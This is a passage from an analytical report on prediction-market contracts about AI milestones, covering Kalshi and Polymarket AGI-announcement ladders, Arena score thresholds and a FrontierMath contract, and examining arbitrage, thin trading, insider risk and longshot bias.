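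Some of that difference may come from the contracts' differing rules rather than mispricing. The language model was told to ignore contrived edge cases and to give contracts the benefit of the doubt when one named a data source and the other did not. By that standard, the two OpenAI contracts would probably count as equivalent, even though their differences could plausibly be worth several cents. Gebele and Matthes did find one clear mismatch among their pairs. For New York's daily high temperature, Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport.

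Gaps also appeared in the largest market, the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump settled according to television networks' calls, and Kalshi's according to the inauguration. Before election night, the prices differed by about 3 cents on average after costs, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods, even though more than $1 billion changed hands on each exchange. An 8-cent gap on a contract with $78,000 of lifetime trading is therefore not very surprising.

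*Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes work on the same election by Ng and colleagues, who found that Polymarket's prices predicted Kalshi's later prices but not the reverse. Those markets were exceptionally active, so the finding gives little reason to trust the exchange that usually moves first when a contract traded $10 in a day.

Traders' arbitrage profits are the most direct evidence of how well they enforce logical relations. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) examined Polymarket questions that settled between 1 April 2024 and 1 April 2025, covering 17,218 yes-or-no contracts and about 86 million orders. It distinguished arbitrage within one market, such as buying every possible outcome for less than a dollar in total, from arbitrage between separate markets whose outcomes are logically linked.

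| Strategy | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying Yes and No on one question for under $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling Yes and No on one question for over $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying Yes on every outcome of an event | $11.1 million |
| Buying No on the outcomes of an event | $17.3 million |
| Selling Yes or No on the outcomes of an event | $0.6 million |
| Trading between separate markets | $0.095 million |

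Traders made about $40 million in total, including $2 million made by one account. Less than 0.3% of the total came from trades between separate markets, partly because linked markets are hard to find. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of markets connected to the US election and marked 1,576 as dependent. Only 13 of those pairs remained after an automated test and a manual check.

Those 13 pairs don't include a market on OpenAI announcing AGI matched with one on any company announcing it. Saguillo and colleagues required a set of outcomes in one market to win exactly when a set in the other did. An OpenAI announcement guarantees an announcement by some company, but the reverse is not true, so the two markets don't qualify. The same-end-date requirement also rules out comparisons between rungs of a date ladder.

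The $40 million is probably too high an estimate of riskless profit, because Saguillo and colleagues grouped each account's trades over about an hour. A trader who bought Yes at 40 cents and, after the price of Yes rose, bought No at 45 cents would appear to have made a 15-cent arbitrage, even if the two prices were never available at the same time.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used a stricter definition and found $291,424 for the same twelve months. It counted only trades on events with several outcomes, where an account either assembled a full set within ten minutes or used Polymarket's conversion tool within seconds of buying. It left out trades pairing Yes and No on the same question because Polymarket keeps both in one order book. In a week of live data with 308 million messages, the Yes and No sides matched exactly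 apart from 20 isolated errors in the data feed.

The conversion tool helps explain why gaps between exchanges last. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes, A, B and C. A No share on A and a No share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same payout as $1 plus a Yes share on C. Polymarket lets traders swap the two No shares for the dollar and the Yes share before the event settles, so they can reuse the dollar immediately.

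Polymarket offers no conversion in the opposite direction. In order-book samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing that would have needed the missing conversion to correct, and only 36 that traders could correct with the existing one. About 97% of the arbitrage profit in their full dataset came from conversions, and the other 3% came from sets that traders had to hold until settlement.

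A trader who holds Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket cannot redeem the two as a pair, because neither exchange recognises the other's shares. The full cost of both stays locked up until the contracts settle or the trader sells the shares. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) finds that this wait lowers prices even when the result is almost certain. Traders therefore have little reason to close a small price gap between the exchanges six months before a deadline, and even less reason when the contracts run to 2030.

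### OpenAI compared with any company

Kalshi's own prices pass the subset test, which requires the OpenAI contract to cost no more than the any-company contract with the same deadline. The next table compares the mid-June prices with those from early April. For April, the any-company figures are midpoints, and the OpenAI figures are unlabelled prices from Solflare, dated a few days earlier.

| Announcement before | OpenAI, April | Any company, April | Ratio | OpenAI, June | Any company, June | Ratio |
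|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 25.5% | 59% | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| 2028 | 26% | 45.5% | 57% | 29% | 44% | 66% |
| 2030 | 44% | 61.5% | 72% | 45% | 70% | 64% |

The ratio is the probability that OpenAI announces by the deadline, given that at least one company does. For 2028, the June prices give 29/44, or 66%. This is not the probability that OpenAI announces first. That probability would also be 66% if OpenAI always announced before its rivals, but close to zero if it always followed a rival by a week, and the prices could be identical in both cases.

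The ratio is therefore only an upper limit on OpenAI's chance of being first. Subtracting the June prices gives a firmer result. They imply a 15% probability that another company announces AGI before 2028 and OpenAI does not, and a 25% probability of the same outcome before 2030. In all those cases another company is first.

Subtracting within each ladder to get single-year probabilities before taking the ratio would be a mistake. In June, the probability of an OpenAI announcement during 2027 was 24%, and the probability that the first announcement by any company would come that year was 32%. Dividing 24% by 32% gives 75%, but the two figures can refer to different announcements. If another company announced in 2026 and OpenAI followed in 2027, only the OpenAI figure for 2027 would include that case. OpenAI's probability for a single year could therefore exceed the any-company figure without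 contradiction.

Small price errors also affect the ratio more when both prices are low. If each June price for 2027 could be wrong by one cent, the ratio could be anywhere from 31% to 55%. For 2028, the same errors give a range of only 62% to 70%.

Announcing AGI first also differs from building it first. The Information notes that two markets on Manifold, where people trade with play money, favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first. Those traders could agree with Kalshi's if they thought OpenAI was more willing to claim it had AGI.

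"Any company" includes firms that do not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable models. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on an August 2026 earnings call that for many tasks "we have achieved AGI". The article treats this as an announcement, but Kalshi's any-company contract requires explicit wording, and whether "for many tasks" meets that requirement is open to dispute. If Huang's remark had counted, it would have lowered OpenAI's share without changing anyone's view of OpenAI's technology.

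The subset test can also reveal inconsistent prices across exchanges. In June, a trader could in principle have paid 12 cents on Kalshi for Yes on an AGI announcement by any company, and 87 cents on Polymarket for No on one by OpenAI. This pair costs 99 cents and pays at least a dollar, provided that any OpenAI statement that counts on Polymarket also counts on Kalshi. One-cent spreads and Kalshi's fee raise the cost to about 100.8 cents, which eliminates the arbitrage.

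The pair would still have been a cheap bet on OpenAI's rivals. It pays $2 if another company announces AGI and OpenAI does not. Including the cost of waiting, the trader breaks even if that outcome has about a 3% chance, and Kalshi's two contracts imply 7%. This suggests that either Polymarket's price was too high or its traders expected Polymarket to accept a statement that Kalshi would reject.

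### An announcement compared with the capability

All these contracts pay on an announcement, not on the technology itself. To see how this affects a forecast, let A be the date of the announcement and C the date when OpenAI has a system that meets a chosen definition of AGI. For any deadline t,

P(C ≤ t) = P(A ≤ t) + P(C ≤ t < A) − P(A ≤ t < C).

The second term on the right is the probability that the system exists by the deadline but OpenAI has not announced it. The third term is the probability that OpenAI has made the claim too early. Kalshi's prices give only P(A ≤ t), so the other two terms must come from other sources.

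Commercial pressure could bring the claim forward. The same Chinese article argues that OpenAI needs to show investors AGI before it goes public in 2027, and reports that Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date. A company can also make a claim on evidence that others do not accept. Huang's remark came as Nvidia celebrated a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that a perfect score on the public demonstration games, which Nvidia had used, was not a perfect score on the benchmark.

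Altman's November remarks suggest a delay. If OpenAI sees progress as gradual, it may never announce that it has reached AGI. It might instead release a series of more capable models and describe them with phrases like "AGI era", which do not clearly satisfy either exchange's rules.

The effect can move the median by years. In June, Kalshi's prices implied a 29% chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2028 and 45% before 2030. If at both dates there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has AGI but has not announced it, and a 4% chance that it has made a premature claim, then the probability that AGI exists is 45% before 2028 and 61% before 2030, which puts the median in 2028 or 2029. If the chances are instead 4% for an unannounced system and 10% for a premature claim, the probability is only 39% before 2030, and the median falls after the last contract's deadline.

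## Math Arena score thresholds on Polymarket and the effect of thin trading

A contract on a test score is less ambiguous than one on an AGI announcement because it settles on a published number. Polymarket has a ladder on the highest score that any AI model will reach by the end of 2026 on the Math leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare AI models. Very few people trade it, and on 26 April 2026 one of its contracts had a bid of 6 cents and an ask of 74 cents, so the prices barely constrain the probability.

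### How Arena calculates a score

A visitor to Arena enters a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, explains that a Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into scores. It gives every AI model a strength and picks the strengths that best predict the votes. On Arena's scale, the probability that a model with score A beats one with score B is

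1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A model with a 25-point lead, the distance between the rungs here, should win about 53.6% of votes. The Math leaderboard counts only votes on mathematical questions. It measures which answers people prefer, so a correct answer can lose to one that is better presented.

Arena's default scores include style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The contracts use scores without this adjustment, according to the rules in *Will any AI model reach 1525 Math Arena Score by December 31*, a page on the Polymarket trade-tracking site Struct.

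### The distribution from midpoints and from full quotes

These were the quotes on 26 April 2026:

| Score reached by the end of 2026 | Yes bid | Yes ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1525 | 92¢ | 94¢ | 93¢ |
| At least 1550 | 63¢ | 77¢ | 70¢ |
| At least 1575 | 6¢ | 74¢ | 40¢ |

Subtracting neighbouring midpoints gives a plausible distribution. Treating each bid and ask as limits, as with the thirteen AGI dates, gives a very different impression:

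| Highest score by the end of 2026 | From midpoints | Range from bids and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1525 | 7% | 6–8% |
| 1525 to 1549 | 23% | 15–31% |
| 1550 to 1574 | 30% | 0–71% |
| 1575 or more | 40% | 6–74% |

The quotes put the median at 1550 or higher but set no upper limit on it. The top two intervals have a combined probability of 63% to 77%, and almost any split between them fits the quotes.

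The midpoint of 40 cents is not a forecast, because nobody had offered to trade at that price. The quotes could look the same whether every trader thought the chance was 10% or every trader thought it was 70%, since neither belief would give them a reason to sell at the 6-cent bid or buy at the 74-cent ask. The midpoint is also cheap to move, as a new bid of 30 cents for ten shares would raise it to 52 cents and put only $3 at risk.

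In May, prices moved on little or no trading. On 18 May, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1550 Math Arena Score by December 31* listed the contract at 56 cents, down 8.5 cents from an hour earlier, although nobody had traded it for 24 hours. With no trades, someone must have moved the price by posting or withdrawing an offer. Orrery marked the contract as illiquid, with only $52.71 in standing offers. On the same day, Orrery's *The market moved* reported that the 1575 contract had fallen 13.5 cents in 24 hours to 16 cents, on a volume of $63.25. It suggested that traders might be reacting to new information from the leaderboard, but such a small volume is weak evidence of that.

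An analyst can estimate the probability of reaching 1575 from the two contracts with narrower spreads, 1525 and 1550. A bell curve through their midpoints has a mean of about 1564 and a standard deviation of 26 points, which gives a 33% chance of reaching 1575. Using their bids and asks instead gives a range of 19% to 53%. This is narrower than the 1575 contract's own range of 6–74%, but only because the analyst has assumed a bell curve.

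### A contract on the record, not the final score

The contracts pay if any model reaches the threshold by the deadline, even if its score later falls. The ladder therefore describes a running maximum, the highest value so far. If S(t) is the top score on day t, the running maximum at the deadline T is

M(T) = the largest S(t) on any day up to T.

Suppose a model reaches 1552 in October and slips to 1546 by December as more people vote. The 1550 contract pays, although no model is above 1550 at the end of the year. A contract on the final score would pay nothing. It should never cost more than a contract on the running maximum with the same threshold, because the second pays whenever the first does.

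The price difference between the two kinds of contract depends on how the top score moves. If it moved up and down in small random steps, the chance of touching a threshold by a date would be about twice the chance of being above it on that date, because a path that touches the threshold is equally likely to finish above or below it. Large jumps change this calculation, as *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) notes for contracts that pay when a price first crosses a level. Arena's top score can jump when a company releases a new model. A model that clears 1550 by 20 points will probably stay above it, so the two kinds of contract would have similar prices.

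Random error in the votes makes a high top score more likely. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested ten equally good versions of a model with that many votes each, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies had tested models privately on Arena and reported scores selectively.

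Arena now labels scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Those votes may lower a score, but a contract on the running maximum could already have been won.

### Several deadlines and several scores

Contracts with different scores and deadlines form a surface G(s, t), the probability that some model has reached score s by date t. Polymarket listed such contracts for Arena's Overall score, which covers all subjects. The prices below come from mid-May 2026 copies of Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by June 30?* and the matching pages for *September 30* and *December 31*. Under Polymarket's usual display rule, each price is either a bid-ask midpoint or the last trade.

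| Overall score | By 30 June | By 30 September | By 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 | 49% | 76% | – |
| 1520 | 20% | 50% | – |
| 1530 | 13% | 30% | – |
| 1540 | – | 28% | – |
| 1550 | – | 15% | 32% |
| 1600 | – | – | 19% |
| 1650 | – | – | 11% |
| 1700 | – | – | 10% |

Probabilities must not rise down a column, as the score threshold increases, or fall across a row, as the deadline gets later. The twelve prices satisfy both conditions.

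No further condition is necessary. To see why, let u be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the record on each date be the highest score whose probability is at least u. This record never falls over time, and its distribution across all values of u matches every price in the table.

The two rules also limit the missing prices. A score of 1600 by September cannot be more likely than 1550 by September, so its probability is at most 15%. A score of 1530 by December must be at least as likely as 1550 by December, so its probability is at least 32%. The rules don't determine which of two outcomes is more likely when one has both a lower score and an earlier deadline, such as 1540 by September compared with 1550 by December.

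Each column gives a distribution of scores on one date, and each row gives a distribution of arrival dates for one score. If T(s) is the date on which a model first reaches score s, then

P(T(s) ≤ t) = G(s, t).

The probability of reaching 1510 rises from 49% by 30 June to 76% by 30 September. Spreading the increase evenly over the quarter puts the median arrival date at about 3 July. The median for 1520 is 30 September, and the median for 1550 is after the end of 2026, if a model ever reaches it. The third-quarter hazard rate is 53% for 1510, 38% for 1520 and 20% for 1530.

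The June and September contracts use scores without style control. The December page words its reference to the leaderboard differently, so an analyst should check that the December contract uses the same version before joining the columns.

The prices for the highest December scores look implausible. They imply that, by December, a model that reaches 1550 has a 59% chance of reaching 1600, one that reaches 1600 has a 58% chance of reaching 1650, and one that reaches 1650 has a 91% chance of reaching 1700. Traders had little reason to expect the last 50 points to be so much easier, so the 10-cent price for 1700 was probably too high.

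The Math contracts can be read the same way for a score of 1550, but with less certainty. Struct's *Will any AI model reach Math Arena Score by June 30* reports that a trader paid 10 cents for the June contract around 20 May. The December contract was at 56 cents in Orrery's snapshot. Together, these prices put the median arrival at about 7 December. A December price of 66 cents would have moved the median to about 8 November, and a price of 46 cents would have moved it past the last deadline.

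### Changes to the leaderboard

Votes determine only the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score would leave every predicted result unchanged. The level of the scale, and therefore whether a model reaches 1550, depends on a convention that Arena can change.

Arena changed its methods while these contracts were open. On 12 May 2026, it began to include votes on comparisons inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. It planned to add earlier votes of this kind over the following month and warned that scores might "shift slightly". It also began correcting for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. A data-processing update in January had changed rankings little, but Arena warned that scores based on fewer votes could move more.

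In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a model's rating before enough people have voted. If such an estimate appeared in the score column, traders could dispute whether it counted. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) reports that on 18 November, Arena tied its scores for AI agents to a fixed group of established models, so that a score would not fall just because the average competitor had improved. That change did not affect the text leaderboard, but a similar one there could move every model's score relative to a fixed threshold.

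Polymarket's contracts on the Overall score stay open if the leaderboard is temporarily offline and resolve to No if it is permanently unavailable, according to Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1530 Overall Arena Score by September 30*.

### Why the spreads are so wide

Very few people had traded the Math contracts. The next table combines four Struct pages on score thresholds: one for 1525, two for 1550 and 1600 by December, and one for 1540 by June.

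| Contract | Record up to | Total volume | Transactions | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 by December | 27 April | $772 | 78 | 30 |
| 1550 by December | 27 April | $362 | 35 | 18 |
| 1600 by December | 21 May | $582 | 55 | 18 |
| 1540 by June | 12 June | About $1,000 | 104 | 34 |

The average transaction was about $10. Even these totals may be too high. The investment firm Paradigm argues in a research note, cited in *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), that Polymarket's volume is being counted twice.

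Contracts that settle soon attract far more money than those that settle months later. On 25 April, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1525 Math Arena Score by December 31* had no trading in the previous 24 hours, while a contract on whether OpenAI would have the best model at the end of April had a volume of $399,300. By June, a similar end-of-month contract on Anthropic had a volume of $2.03 million. In late 2025, The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

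With so few offers, one small order can move the price a lot. Around 20 May, one trader bought 131 No shares on 1540 by June for about $97. The matching entries in Struct's list show that this order used up offers equivalent to Yes prices of 30, 29 and then 26 cents. A day earlier, another trader had paid 54 cents for Yes, and the two spent less than $130 between them. At 54 cents, 1540 was more expensive than 1530, for which someone had recently paid an average of 48.7 cents.

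Fees explain little of the 68-cent spread. The dollar amounts in Struct's list imply that these buyers paid about one cent per share in fees when the price was near 50 cents, and less when it was further from that.

Market makers, the traders who keep offers open on both sides, also risk trading with people who know more than they do. If a market maker offers Yes at 40 cents and an employee of an AI company knows that a strong model is about to appear, the employee buys and the market maker loses money. Dalen adds that market makers cannot easily hedge this risk. They cannot buy an Arena score the way a bank that sells an option on a share can buy the share.

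The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how this fear alone creates a spread. Suppose a fraction a of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the market maker's own probability is p, the break-even prices are

ask = p(1 + a) / [p(1 + a) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

bid = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 + a)].

The ask is above p because a purchase makes it more likely that the buyer knows the answer is Yes. The bid is below p because a sale makes No more likely in the same way. If p is the midpoint of the April quotes, insiders would have to make up about 8% of traders to explain the spread on 1525, about 17% for 1550, and about 70% for 1575. The last figure is implausible, especially since nobody in April could have known the year's highest score. A simpler explanation is that no one had made a serious offer in the 1575 contract.

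An exchange can encourage such offers. Kalshi has a market-maker program and a liquidity incentive program, both cited in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026). These programs cost the exchange or its partners money, so they are more likely to support popular contracts than one with 18 traders.

### Insider trading

Employees have unusually good information about Arena scores, because a company that tests a model anonymously before release may know roughly how it will rank before the public knows it exists. The Information reported that companies were "scrambling" to prevent employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information. The exchanges are also trying to stop this betting, which has become a serious problem for them, as the title of ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) indicates.

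Evidence on how common insider trading is comes mostly from markets on other subjects. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 longshot bets on Polymarket and classified the 12,355 accounts that made them. It labelled 556 accounts (4.5%) as potential insiders and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. These labels are based on betting patterns, which cannot prove that someone had secret information.

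Two cases from late 2026 show how hard it is to tell. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026). In November, The New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate elections. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, Abrams (2026) found that the trader's wider record suggested other explanations.

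Insiders can make a price more accurate but the market worse for other traders. An employee who buys Yes before a strong release moves the price in the right direction, but market makers who expect such trades widen their spreads or leave. On the Math ladder, an analyst cannot tell from the price alone whether a $97 order reflects inside knowledge, a considered forecast or a guess.

### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

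More money usually narrows the spread but does not guarantee an accurate price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%, so a contract at 70 cents paid out more than 70% of the time. On Kalshi, large political trades were associated with an even stronger bias, while the estimate for Polymarket was less precise. The bias also varied with subject and time to settlement. Prices of weather contracts close to settlement were too far from 50%.

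A contract with low daily volume can still be informative. Mohanty and Krishnamachari found that Kalshi's recession contracts had low turnover but median open interest of $456,648, the highest of the series they studied. Changes in the prices of these contracts improved forecasts of Bitcoin's volatility more reliably than changes in the prices of interest-rate contracts did, but reduced mean squared error by only about 2%. This tests whether price changes contain information, not whether 30-cent contracts pay out 30% of the time.

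Those recession contracts had hundreds of thousands of dollars in open positions, whereas the Math contracts had lifetime volumes of a few hundred dollars, so the research is not evidence that a contract with a 68-cent spread can still give a good forecast. It suggests that an analyst should check the current spread, the money behind the offers and the age of the last trade before relying on total volume. By these standards, only the 1525 contract had a usable price in April, with a two-cent spread and about $5,000 in standing offers.

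### The scores since April

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the Math leaderboard with a score of 1,537, according to Arena (2026). Two other models scored 1,530. These scores are above the 1,525 threshold and below 1,550, but they include style control, which the contracts exclude.

The two versions are not interchangeable. In May, traders paid 99.9 cents for the June contract on 1520, so they considered that score already reached. But on the November leaderboard with style control, the highest score among models Arena had listed by May was only 1516, for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this difference may also come from later votes and changes in method. Arena publishes its past scores as a dataset, so anyone can calculate the running maximum instead of relying on a single day's leaderboard.

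The December contracts run until 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. If the scores without style control are similar, the 1525 contract will pay, and the record must rise another 13 points for the 1550 contract to pay. Releasebot lists no additions to the text leaderboard between 24 November and 3 December. If the record stays between 1525 and 1549, the outcome will be one to which April's midpoints gave a 23% probability and the full quotes gave 15% to 31%.

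## The FrontierMath contract, the expired AGI dates and longshot bias

Polymarket also lists a contract on a second mathematics test, FrontierMath. In spring 2026, its price implied about a 23% chance that an AI model would score at least 90% by the end of the year, and models passed 90% in September. As of early April, Kalshi's contracts on an AGI announcement before July 2026 and before October 2026 had last traded at similar prices, 17 and 19 cents. Both very probably resolved to No.

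The first result might suggest that traders pay too little for unlikely AI outcomes, and the other two that they pay too much. Large studies of contracts on other subjects mostly find a longshot bias, meaning traders pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. An analyst can correct a ladder for this bias, but it is doubtful whether a correction based on other subjects suits AI.

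### A 23-cent contract on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3 contain 295 problems, and Tier 4 contains 43 harder ones.

The contract pays if a model scores 90% or more on the "FrontierMath Exam" by 31 December 2026. Epoch AI is the main source for the result, but a consensus of credible reporting can also settle the contract. An undated Polymarket page showed a 23% chance. The same page listed the best score as of 13 May as 52.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

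The price may be several weeks newer than that score. Polymarket's page lists total trading of $66,269, while Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* listed $58,279 from 189 traders as of 12 June. Total volume cannot fall, so either the two sites count it differently or the 23% price dates from after 12 June.

The date matters because Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test on 12 June, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12. If the recorded answer had been wrong in all 147 cases, a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, but a score of 90% may still have been impossible before the correction. Traders in May therefore had to estimate both how good the models would become and whether anyone would fix the test.

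Forecasters had suspected errors in the benchmark, but not so many. On Metaculus, where people forecast without betting money, a commenter on the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* gave "error rate is probably 10%" as a reason to doubt a high score. The question resolved to No.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's new model that month, reports 98% on the corrected Tier 4. The 94% and 98% scores probably cover different problems. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 40 correct answers round to 98%, but no number of correct answers rounds to 94%.

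The contract doesn't specify a tier or version of the test. Traders could have disputed the result if models had passed 90% only on the easier tiers, but GPT-6 Astra passed it on the hardest one. On 12 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. Under the rules, the contract should therefore pay Yes. The June listing still shows the contract as open, but it is too early to confirm the settlement.

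Traders on Manifold, the play-money site, were even further off. The market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* had eight brackets, and on 9 May the one for 90% or more was at 4%. The prices implied a median score of about 68%. Unlike Polymarket's contract, this market had a rule for corrected versions of the test, which count if they are comparably difficult.

Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* describes a Polymarket contract with identical wording but a deadline one year earlier, at the end of 2025. It drew $155,000 in trading and should have settled as No, because the best score by the deadline was 40%.

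### The AGI dates that passed

Kalshi's 2024 and 2025 contracts on an AGI announcement by OpenAI resolved to No as soon as each year ended, according to Octagon AI.

The evidence on the any-company contracts for July and October 2026 is less direct. In mid-June, Kalshi's contract for an announcement before 2027 still cost 12 cents. It would have cost close to a dollar if a qualifying announcement had already been made, so the July contract could have paid out only if one came in the last two weeks of June.

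The outcome of the October contract is slightly less certain because of the August remark by Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's "AGI era" statement in September, neither of which clearly meets Kalshi's rules. On 28 October, an EconoTimes article still described it as an open question whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which would be odd if OpenAI had already announced AGI. The article does not cover other companies, but a No is still much more likely than a Yes.

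### Why a few results cannot reveal a bias

The next table shows how likely these results were under different assumptions about the prices. It gives the probability that the FrontierMath contract would pay Yes and the October AGI contract would pay No, assuming the two are independent.

| Assumption | True chance, FrontierMath | True chance, AGI before October | Chance of these results |
|---|---|---|---|
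| Prices were twice too high | 11.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Prices were accurate | 23% | 19% | 19% |
| Prices were half what they should have been | 46% | 38% | 29% |

The results are about 1.5 times as likely if the prices were too low as if the prices were accurate, and about 1.8 times as likely if the prices were accurate as if they were too high. These ratios are too small to change much for someone who already had good reasons to expect longshot bias.

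The July contract adds nothing to this calculation. If no company announced AGI before October, none did so before July, so the two contracts provide only one observation. Earlier prices of the FrontierMath contract add no observations either, because everyone who bought it during the year was betting on the same event.

Detecting a modest bias takes many contracts. Suppose contracts priced at 17 cents pay out 13% of the time. With n independent contracts, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.376/√n, so a four-point gap equals two standard errors when n is roughly 350.

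AI contracts are not independent, because a year of fast progress makes most of them more likely to pay. If n contracts have an average correlation of ρ, their average result is only as informative as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent contracts. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty AI contracts are worth about three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3.

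The FrontierMath contract is also a selected example. It attracts attention because it was cheap and paid out, while few people write about the many cheap contracts that expired worthless. A fair test would have to choose its contracts before anyone knew the results.

### Longshot bias in large samples

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. It excludes contracts that had less than $1,000 of trading, had a final spread above 20 cents or lasted less than a day. For each contract, it uses the last trade before closing and, where available, the last trade at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. This gives 156,986 prices for Yes and as many for No.

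Prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. A small error in probability causes a large percentage loss on a cheap contract. Buyers of 5-cent contracts that pay out 3% of the time lose 40% on average before fees, while buyers of 95-cent contracts that pay out 98% of the time gain only about 3%.

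Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the profit on a Yes contract:

average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents.

If prices were accurate, both numbers would be zero. The line gives a loss of about 1.2 cents on a 17-cent contract, so such contracts paid out about 15.8% of the time.

Expensive contracts have different implied payout frequencies depending on whether several contracts on a question can pay at once, as on a date ladder, or only one can, as in a set of brackets. The table gives the payout frequencies implied by a separate line for each kind of contract.

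| Price of Yes | Several contracts can pay | Only one can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5¢ | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 17¢ | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| 50¢ | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| 61¢ | 61.4% | 60.3% |
| 95¢ | 96.6% | 94.9% |

The first column shows ordinary longshot bias, with cheap contracts priced too high and expensive ones too low. In the second column, Yes is too expensive at every price, which suggests that traders prefer to buy Yes. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, where traders bought too much Yes in markets that mostly settled as No. On the later rungs of an AGI ladder, longshot bias would make a 61-cent Yes slightly too cheap, while a general preference for Yes would make it too expensive.

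Losses also differed between makers, who post offers on Kalshi, and takers, who accept them. Makers lost 9.64% on average and takers lost 31.46%, after fees, which only takers paid at the time. Both averages can be negative because they count every contract equally, regardless of price. When a 5-cent Yes expires worthless, its buyer loses 100%, while the buyer of the matching 95-cent No gains about 5%. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

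Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less. The last trade in a cheap contract is therefore often at the ask, and part of its excess price is the spread. Bid-ask midpoints should need a smaller correction than these last-trade prices did.

The bias appeared in every subject category, though none of them was technology. The slope of the line was 0.020 for entertainment, 0.034 for economics, 0.058 for cryptocurrency and 0.053 for a mixed category called "Other". The slope was smaller in early 2025 than in 2024, which may mean that traders were learning. It was only slightly smaller for heavily traded contracts, at 0.032 for the most-traded fifth compared with 0.045 for the least-traded fifth.

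Every price in this sample was from within ten days of closing, but in early April Kalshi's July 2026 AGI contract had almost three months left, and its latest-dated one had almost five years. The best evidence on distant deadlines comes from InTrade, an earlier prediction market. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen (2013) found that InTrade's prices were too high for longshots and too low for favourites well before closing, but not close to it. Page and Clemen attributed this to the wait for payment, which makes traders unwilling to pay full value for a likely outcome. The wait cannot explain most of the bias on Kalshi, because that bias was strong even on the last day.

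The bias does not appear in every market. Berg and Rietz (2019) found none in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that the direction of the error changed with the subject and the time to settlement. An analyst therefore cannot assume that AI contracts with distant deadlines have the average bias of all contracts.

### Taste for risk and misperception

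Economists have two main explanations for longshot bias. One is that some traders enjoy risk. A 5-cent contract can return twenty times its price, and these traders will pay more than the contract is worth for that chance, as lottery players do, even if they know the odds.

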